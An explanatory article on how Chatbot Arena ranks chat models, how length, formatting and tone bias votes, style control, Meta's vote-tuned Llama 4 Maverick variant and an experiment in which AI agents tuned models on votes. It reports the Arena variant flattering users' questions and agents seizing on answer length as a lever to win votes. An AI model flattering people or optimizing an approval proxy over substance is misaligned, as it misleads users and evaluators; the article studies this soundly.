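# Chatbot Arena: style bias, style control and optimizing for the leaderboard

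## How Chatbot Arena ranks models, and what its score stands for

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chat models by popular vote. A visitor asks two anonymous models the same question, reads both answers and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to compute a score for each model and ranks the models by score. LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, opened the site in spring 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena, then Arena, and a company also called Arena now runs it.

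AI developers watch the ranking before they release a model, and many readers take it to show which model is best. Three disputes have cast doubt on that interpretation. In 2024 the operators began to adjust scores for the length and formatting of answers, because both influence votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for chat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site published the same month, criticized the private testing of unreleased models, among other things. All three are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize for it.

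### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor to Chatbot Arena enters a request, such as one for a cover letter. The platform chooses two models, sends the request to both and shows their answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both models until one seems better, and then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The site's operators call each comparison a battle.

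Chatbot Arena's operators ask voters to compare two answers instead of grading each one because, they explain, it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they like more (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site suggests no questions, so that the prompts reflect what people want to ask. The operators also discard conversations that mention a model's or a company's name, since a voter who knows which model is which no longer votes blind. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. By spring 2025, the total had passed 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

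### From votes to a score

A model's share of wins would make a poor ranking, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength number and predicts who wins from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

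Equivalently, the log-odds of a win for A, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), equal a − b.

The strengths come from a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. As Arena describes it, each battle becomes a row with one column per model, set to +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model wins and 0 if it loses. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In practice, the operators reweight the battles because some pairs meet more often than others.

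Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the scale is a matter of convention. Chatbot Arena borrows the scale of Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. It multiplies each strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. A lead of d points then predicts a win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of the votes between them. A 200-point lead corresponds to 76%, and a 10-point lead to 51.4%.

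Under the Bradley-Terry model, leads add up, and early votes reported by Chiang and colleagues give an example. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its 2,564 battles against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a lead of about 131 points. That older version won 80% of its 197 battles against Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, for a lead of about 241 points. The combined lead of about 372 points implies that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mistral 7B 89% of the time, and it won 90% of their 144 battles.

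The site at first computed true Elo ratings, which change after every game. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but it makes the ratings depend on the order of the votes. The operators switched to the Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes together, because it gives better statistical estimates.

### How many votes a score needs

The same formula also gives the precision of the estimate. When two models are equally strong, each wins a vote with probability p = 1/2, so a vote carries p(1 − p) = 1/4 of a unit of statistical information about the log-odds. After n votes the information is n/4, so the standard error is 2/√n, or 174 × 2/√n in Arena points.

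| Votes for a model | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | ±22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | ±12 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | ±7 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | ±4 |

These figures treat the opponents' scores as known. The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score. With 3,000 votes for each model, the gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 10-point lead could easily be luck. Scores are also less precise when battles are lopsided. For the same number of votes, the standard error is two-thirds larger at a 90% win rate than at 50%.

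Rank alone doesn't show how close two scores are, because a model half a point ahead still ranks one place higher. Since November 2025, Arena has shown two figures beside each score: the raw rank and a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst place consistent with the models' confidence intervals.

The confidence intervals reflect only random variation in which votes were collected. If most voters prefer long answers, that preference is part of the score, and collecting more votes will narrow the intervals without removing it.

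### What the score measures

An Arena score estimates how often the site's visitors prefer a model's answers to those of the other listed models, on prompts the visitors choose themselves. The site does not sample its visitors to represent a wider public. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and warned that prompts typed into a chat page may differ from those used in professional work. They also noted that their study covered helpfulness but not safety.

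People usually go further and treat the score as a measure of general quality, and there is some evidence for this. The operators took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers again, blind, checking facts with a search engine for three to five minutes per battle. The public's votes agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

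Those errors favored the weaker model. The public gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the wins against Llama-2-13B, while the two experts gave it 89% and 87%. In Arena points, that is a lead of about 250 for the public and roughly 370 and 330 for the experts, so hasty voting shrank the measured gap between a strong model and a weak one. Agreement on models so far apart in quality is weak evidence that voters can rank the best models, whose faults are harder to spot.

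The score is also purely relative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Voters became harder to satisfy while their preferences between the models held steady, which is reassuring for the ranking. However, a high score doesn't show that users found the answers good enough.

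The overall ranking may match the preferences of few individual voters. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 users in a public Chatbot Arena dataset who had voted in at least 25 battles, then compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 using Bradley-Terry and 0.43 using Elo ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The paper concludes that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for most users.

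That conclusion is too strong for the data. Users had about 59 prompts each on average, spread over some 20 models, so a typical model appeared perhaps six times in a user's record. By the formula above, six votes leave a standard error of around 140 points, enough to scramble almost any ranking even if all 115 users had identical tastes. The same votes also produced both 0.04 and 0.43, which suggests that the estimation method matters a great deal here. A fair test would measure how well an equally small number of votes, drawn at random from all users, reproduces the overall ranking.

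Gârbacea and colleagues have some evidence that the differences in users' tastes are real. The topics and writing style of a user's prompts predicted that user's ratings better than the average ranking did, with an error 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry. But they measured this on 18 users, and chose the design of their prediction model based on its results for the same 18. Tastes very likely differ, but it remains unclear by how much.

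### Why the score became a target

Chatbot Arena's rankings matter outside academia. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes the leaderboard as the de facto public ranking of leading models, "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles". A few points can decide which model is first, and taking first place gets press coverage. The Next Web (2026) reported that laboratories consult the leaderboard before releases and product decisions, but noted that it measures which answers people prefer, not whether they are correct.

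The site also became a business. It moved from LMSYS's pages to its own web address in September 2024. In September 2025 LMArena, as the company was then called, launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for businesses and for the laboratories whose models it ranks. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, triple its valuation about eight months earlier, according to Reuters. By June its paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Its latest round, in October 2026, raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

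The company has promised that the site "will always be a neutral, open, community-driven space", but its customers include firms with a lot to gain or lose from their rankings. The project already had industry money in 2024, when its paper thanked Google and Microsoft among its supporters.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. It distinguishes the goal, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy that people select on instead. For Chatbot Arena, the goal is a model's quality and the proxy is its Arena score.

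| Variant | What goes wrong | Example on a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting high values also selects lucky noise | The model in first place probably owes part of its lead to lucky votes |
| Extremal | Selection leads into a range where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds | Voters can tell a poor model from a good one, but miss the subtle errors that separate the two best |
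| Causal | Someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something tied to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal | A developer trains a model to write longer answers because good answers tend to be long |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the fact that others rely on the proxy | A developer in search of publicity enters a special version built to please voters |

The regressional kind can occur without bad intentions or anyone reacting to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post replying to an earlier version of the scheme, therefore questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law. The post also describes the adversarial category as too broad to be of much use. The division is still practical for a leaderboard because the remedies differ. More votes reduce the part of a score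 that comes from luck, but not the part a developer gains by learning what voters like.

Adversarial cases often arise from a reward. In the stock example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill. Publicity and investment similarly reward developers for raising their Arena scores. But the first three variants can mislead even a developer who uses the score in good faith to decide which version of a model is better.

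The causal variant is the easiest to run into by accident. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when developers train a model too hard against an automated stand-in for human judgement, illustrates it with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length and quality rise together in ordinary data. If a model learns to write longer answers because they win approval, its answers get longer without becoming more informative.

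## Style control: how far length and formatting move the ranking

In the summer of 2024, Chatbot Arena users were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users expected from everyday experience. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* traced much of this to the length and formatting of the answers and introduced style control, a second version of the ranking that adjusts for both.

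### How the adjustment works

In the ordinary ranking, the log-odds that model A beats model B equal the difference between their Bradley-Terry strengths, a − b. Style control adds a term for each of four features: the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The equation becomes

log-odds(A beats B) = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

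Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is that feature's style coefficient. The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together from the same votes.

LMSYS measures the relative difference between two answers by dividing the gap by the total, (A − B)/(A + B), and then rescales the result so that one unit equals one standard deviation. Before rescaling, an answer of 500 tokens against one of 520 gives −0.02, while 20 tokens against 40 gives −0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, starts from the raw gap and would treat the two pairs alike.

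The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's answers vary in length. If two models meet many times and each wins more often when its own answer is longer, the length coefficient is positive. The regression applies the same coefficient to the average difference in length between the models, so a model that usually writes longer answers than its opponents loses the points it gained from the extra length.

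LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone. Multiplying a coefficient by 174 converts it to Arena points, shown here in parentheses:

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (43) | – | 0.267 (46) |
| Lists | 0.031 (5) | 0.111 (19) | – |
| Headers | 0.024 (4) | 0.044 (8) | – |
| Bold | 0.019 (3) | 0.056 (10) | – |

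One standard deviation of extra length adds about 43 points, which raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all three formatting features gains only about 13 points. The coefficient for lists more than triples when length is left out of the regression, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

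### Which models moved

The adjustment changed the overall ranking as follows, with ties sharing a rank:

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

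In the raw ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model. After the full adjustment, Sonnet rose to fourth, GPT-4o-mini fell to 11th and Grok-2-mini fell to 18th. These three models moved in the same directions on Hard Prompts, a category of more demanding requests, where Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th. Claude 3 Opus also rose in that category, from 14th to seventh. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially too, but it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on Hard Prompts.

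Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from the formatting adjustment and only two from the length adjustment, even though length has the largest coefficient. The size of a correction depends on the model's style as well as the coefficient, so Opus probably used much less formatting than its rivals but wrote answers of fairly ordinary length.

### Emoji, tone and the default ranking

By April 2025, newer models seemed to be writing in a more emotional style. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and tone to the regression. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five classes by tone, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238 (41 points). The coefficient was 0.029 (5 points) for a very positive tone, −0.043 (−7 points) for a negative tone, and −0.004 (less than one point) for emoji.

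Tone seems to matter much more in the raw win rates than in the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. The regression coefficients are on a different scale, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of this advantage comes from other features of those answers, such as their length or the models that wrote them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. One proposed explanation is that users sometimes ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me". When tone and emoji were added to the adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

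Style control had become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025. That month, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched its separate web search leaderboard back to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently there. Arena still publishes the text ranking with and without style control, and the leaderboard history it released in April 2026 includes both versions.

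In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases, adding a term to the regression for each. Both appeared in battles that Arena had begun to start partway through some ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left, and also favored models from the same organization as the model they had been chatting with. Removing the effect of position is uncontroversial because position on the screen is clearly not part of an answer's quality, but it is much less clear that the effect of length should be removed.

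### Does the adjustment remove bias or quality?

Voters may prefer a long answer because it looks thorough or because its content is better, and style control may not fully separate the two. LMSYS acknowledged this in the post that introduced the method. The analysis is observational, and length may correlate with quality in ways the regression doesn't measure. The post gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

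A little algebra shows the problem. Let q be the difference in quality between two answers beyond what the models' strengths predict, and let δ be its weight in the vote. Suppose that each standard deviation of extra length comes with κ more quality on average. A regression that leaves out q then estimates a length coefficient of roughly

γ + δκ

The γ term is the effect of length itself, and the δκ term is the effect of the better content that tends to come with it. Votes alone cannot show how the measured 0.249 divides between the two. If it is all γ, style control removes a bias, but if it is all δκ, style control penalizes models for giving fuller answers. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials to find out.

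Researchers can also compare both rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. If style control mostly removes bias, the adjusted ranking should agree with those tests better than the raw one does. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) made this comparison in *What Wins a Vote?*, using data from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. They analyzed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and measured only the text voters could see when they voted.

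The study produced two adjusted rankings of 116 models. The first controls only for formatting (bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji). The second also controls for length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. One standard deviation of extra bold text raised the odds of winning by 19% with the first set of controls and by 11% (about 18 Arena points) with the second. With the second set, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Chatbot Arena's, because the French study standardized the raw differences between answers instead of the relative ones.

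The joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. But the adjusted rankings did not agree better with benchmarks of capability. The main comparison covered 38 models and used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.079 to +0.054. The joint adjustment lowered it to 0.635, and the interval for that change also includes zero, though barely.

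Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks in the study. However, the comparisons use overlapping sets of models, and some cover only ten, so a modest improvement in correlation is still possible. Neither of the study's adjustments matches Chatbot Arena's, since the first leaves out length and the second includes much more. Benchmarks also measure whether a model can solve a problem, while a user may reasonably prefer the clearer of two correct answers. Even so, the study does not support the common assumption that a style-controlled ranking is closer to a ranking by ability.

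On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. It also lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, while the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed in fourth. The comparison with the Epoch index does not include GPT-5.3, so it cannot show whether style control corrected that model's rank.

Other results from the French data are mixed on whether the effect of formatting is a bias. In the joint model, extra bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user had sent one message, but by only 3.1% after several. Voters may rely on layout when they have little else to judge by, which would make the effect a bias. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Bold text was also associated with more wins in summaries and advice, where it can guide the reader, but not in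 translations, where it has little use. This is consistent with voters rewarding formatting when it helps them, although the researchers sorted the prompts with a rough keyword method that they had not validated.

Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the votes are consistent with both explanations. They recommend publishing the two rankings side by side and running experiments that change an answer's formatting but not its content.

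### An experiment with deliberately flawed answers

In an early experiment, reported in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled the answers themselves. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways and edited the results by hand where necessary. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors of varying seriousness, and others imitated the mistakes of someone learning English. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress. Each type of answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

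The researchers paid 377 crowd workers to judge 5,280 pairs of answers, and had 20 experts judge a sample of 200. From these choices they calculated an Elo rating for each type of answer:

| Type of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
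| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The crowd rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short, correct answers, while the experts rated the short, correct answers higher.

This is only partial evidence of a bias toward length, because a 50-word answer usually contains less information than a 100-word one. The experts also rated the correct answer 133 points lower when it was half as long. The result for accuracy is clearer because it compares answers of equal length. Several major errors lowered a long answer's rating by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. Each expert rating has a standard error of about 60 points, but a difference of 270 is too large to be due to chance.

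The crowd workers were paid to judge answers to assigned questions, and Chatbot Arena's visitors may read answers to their own questions more carefully. But today's models rarely make mistakes as crude as the advice about coffee, and subtler errors are harder for anyone to notice.

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Search agents estimate the probability that each checkable claim in an answer is true, and the answer with the higher average wins the comparison on factuality. The combined ranking gives these results a weight of 25%. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and preference scores. Most of the models at the top of the preference ranking lose points as the weight on factuality increases. Some of this decline is expected, because the best models on one measure are usually less exceptional on another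 that correlates with it only weakly.

Arena's announcement also views style differently from the original case for style control. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", it says, because communicating well is part of a chat model's job. The company is more worried that an attractive answer can hide errors, which fact-checking looks for directly. But fact-checking does not show how much of the preference for length is justified, since a long answer can be accurate and still padded.

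### What developers can still gain from style

Style control reduces the benefit of padding answers. If a developer made a model's answers one standard deviation shorter without losing any votes, the model's adjusted score would rise by about 43 points. Users would probably welcome the shorter answers. But the regression corrects only for the features it includes, so a developer keeps most of the benefit from any other feature that wins votes.

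Variety of vocabulary may be one such feature. In the French study, an increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or about 27 Arena points, a stronger association than for bold text or length. It is not among the four features that LMSYS chose, and adjusting for length would remove very little of its effect because the two were almost unrelated. The study doesn't prove that varied wording causes wins, and it may partly reflect more specific content. But a developer who trains a model on human votes doesn't need to know which features matter, because the training will favor whatever wins.

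A developer can also benefit from the features that style control does include, because each has a single coefficient that represents an average effect. On Compar:IA, each standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. A developer who lengthened only the short answers would gain more votes than an average correction takes away. Chatbot Arena's relative measure of length reduces this problem, but bold text raises a similar one. The increase in the odds of winning associated with bold text ranged from 15% on education to 64% on politics and government, so a model that uses bold mainly where voters like it can gain an advantage.

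Arena could control for more style features or let their effects vary by topic. Each change would remove another way to gain votes through style, but might also remove more of the quality that correlates with style. In the French data, the adjustment with the most features also had the lowest correlation with the Epoch index.

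## Llama 4 Maverick: a model tuned for Arena voters

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" on Chatbot Arena. This experimental version was not the one Meta had released, and its score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

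### The launch and the dispute

The words "experimental chat version" were easy to miss. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on launch day, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction once he noticed the phrase. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reported in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that many people found Maverick behaved very differently on Chatbot Arena than on other services, even when they used the system prompt, or standing instructions, that Meta recommended.

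Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the mixed reports on services that had not finished setting up the models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). He also denied that Meta had trained the models on benchmark test questions. Faulty setups may well have hurt Maverick's first reviews, but they don't explain the different behavior on Chatbot Arena, where visitors were talking to another version.

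According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimized for chat. Meta had disclosed some of this at launch. It entered the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. However, heise online points out that Meta never said the score did not apply to the downloadable model. In the launch post, Meta also cited the score as evidence of good value. Services charge per token written, so a version that writes longer answers costs more per answer.

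The site's operators responded on April 8 that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes, and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. They also announced a policy update to make evaluations fair and reproducible. Outsiders could not reproduce the score of 1417 because they had no access to the model that earned it.

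### How the two versions wrote

In the published battles, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. One reader of AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, complained that nearly every answer opened with a line such as "That's a very insightful question!" and that replies to simple questions often ran past 1,000 words.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for measuring the personality of AI models, compared the two versions more systematically. In its results, a positive number means that a trait was stronger in the Arena version, and a value near 1 means that this was true in nearly every comparison:

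| Trait | Strength in the Arena version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.92 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |

The two versions had similar rates of refusing requests and admitting uncertainty. The tuned version was slightly worse at following the requested format, which is the only sign in these figures that the tuning may have made the answers less useful.

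Critics thought the Arena version was worse. Mowshowitz, in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, called the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad". Lambert found the Arena version's character "juvenile" but thought the released version was smart and had a reasonable tone. Both critics knew which model they were reading, but the voters who preferred its answers weren't told. Lambert also wrote that other open models had got worse at math or coding when their developers tuned them for Chatbot Arena. It is unclear whether this happened to Maverick, because Meta had not released the Arena version and outsiders couldn't run benchmarks on it.

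### How much of the gap was style?

The operators added the downloadable version, and by April 12 it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder. It was 35th a few weeks later, when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

Style control moved the experimental version from second place to fifth and lowered its score by 110 points, from 1417 to 1307. Much of that drop probably came from a shift in the whole scale, since a model that lost 110 points relative to its rivals would likely fall more than three places. LMSYS's 2024 coefficients imply a gain of about 56 points for a model whose answers are one standard deviation ahead of its opponents' on all four style features. That would raise its chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 58%.

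That is a substantial advantage, but the four features probably don't explain most of the gap between the two versions. If they explained all of it, style control would lift the released model from 32nd to around fifth. Claude 3 Opus, which benefited more than most models from the adjustment in 2024, rose only six places overall.

Some of the remaining gap may come from traits that style control doesn't measure, such as enthusiasm and compliments. When the operators added tone and emoji to the regression later that month, the experimental version fell further. Luck may also have helped. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before the launch. The best of many scores tends to be partly due to luck. The chat tuning may also have made some answers better.

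The released model was stronger than 32nd place suggests, though weaker than second place implied. It ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch's index of capability benchmarks at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Epoch's index and Chatbot Arena cover different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable. On another combined index, from Artificial Analysis, Maverick scored 49, one point below GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also did poorly on Chatbot Arena, ranking below the older Qwen 2.5. If many developers tune their models to please voters, a model without that tuning will rank below others of equal ability.

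### What Zuckerberg and LeCun said later

Zuckerberg confirmed in the interview with Patel, excerpted by Willison (2025), that the tuning was deliberate. He said his team found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said Meta would rely mainly on how people use its products. He also said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a great model despite its low rank. These are fair criticisms of the leaderboard, but Meta had featured its own Arena score in the launch post less than a month earlier.

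Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* in January 2026. He said the team had improved its scores by using different models for different benchmarks. He also said Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's generative AI organization.

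LeCun's account fits what was already known about Chatbot Arena and suggests that Meta used special versions on other benchmarks too. But he was probably not a direct witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving Meta after disagreements about its research. His quoted remarks don't support the separate charge that Meta trained its models on the test questions.

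### An experiment in training on votes

Meta did not publish how it tuned the experimental version. Its launch post describes only the general training process for Maverick, which ends with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and Chatbot Arena votes come in this form. Mowshowitz thought Meta had optimized either for the Arena rankings or for a similar ranking process of its own.

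A public experiment from October 2026 shows what a developer can gain from such votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same untuned NVIDIA model, with about 30 billion parameters, and six days to turn it into a chat assistant. Visitors to a conference and an associated website compared the assistants in blind battles. Each agent then received its model's battles (213 to 276 per model), including the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. The new models competed in a second round. NVIDIA's own chat version of the model was included in both rounds as a fixed reference.

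In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times the length of the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The researchers didn't tell the agents about this pattern, but some found it. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its training data and system prompt to encourage longer answers. Another used an automated judge to choose between versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, the judge predicted votes about as well as answer length alone did.

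Eight of the ten agents trained on the answers voters preferred. Four paired each winning answer with a worse one, and the other four used the winning answers as examples to imitate. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own corrected answers, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash did not train on its battles.

Eight of the ten models narrowed their style-controlled gap to the reference, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. The results for five of them show how differently the votes and the benchmarks could move. Benchmark progress is the share of the distance from the untuned model to NVIDIA's version that a model has covered, in percentage points:

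| Agent that trained the model | Median answer length (tokens) | Raw gain on the reference | Style-controlled gain | Change in benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | +305 | +172 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | +91 | +98 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | +97 | +68 | −18 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | +15 | −13 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | −72 | +6 | +11 |

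The DeepSeek-trained model gained 305 points, by far the most. Its agent trained it on the winning answers from its battles, repeated 60 times in a larger mix of data, and wrote a new system prompt. Style control removes 133 of those points, and the rest may be real improvement. A fifth of the model's first-round answers were shorter than 150 characters, so many users had probably received answers that were too short, and writing more was a sensible response to their votes.

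Models could also gain votes without writing longer answers. With style control, the Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed almost the same length. The Astra-trained model's answers became about 40% shorter, and it stayed level with the reference with style control, but in the raw ratings it fell from 21 points behind the reference to 93 behind. A developer who cared only about the raw ranking would have considered the shorter answers a mistake.

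Across all ten models, the change in median answer length has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the raw gain, so the models whose answers grew most tended to gain most. The correlation with the style-controlled gain is 0.61. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.65 could be due to chance, so this second link is much less certain.

Eight of the ten models improved, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because all ten results depend on the reference model's rating. That model joined late in the first round, and the 95% interval for its style-controlled rating runs from 990 to 1200. If its first-round rating was 28 points too high, the median gain disappears. Comparisons among the ten models don't depend on the reference model's rating, although each model's own rating is still uncertain by roughly 35 to 70 points. The agents also had three extra days of training, so even a real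 gain may not have come from the votes; the MiniMax-trained model improved by 68 points without training on them.

Gains in style-controlled ratings were not clearly related to changes on benchmarks (ρ = −0.19). The MiniMax-trained model lost 18 points of benchmark progress, though mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs required. The Astra-trained model had the largest known benchmark gain in the table and also fell the most in the raw votes.

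## The Leaderboard Illusion: private testing and access to Arena data

Maverick's experimental version was one of many that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before the launch. At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* described how common such testing was, combining several sources that covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. It argued that a few large developers could test many private variants (unreleased versions entered under an alias) and publish only the best score. It also found that the largest developers received most of the site's data.

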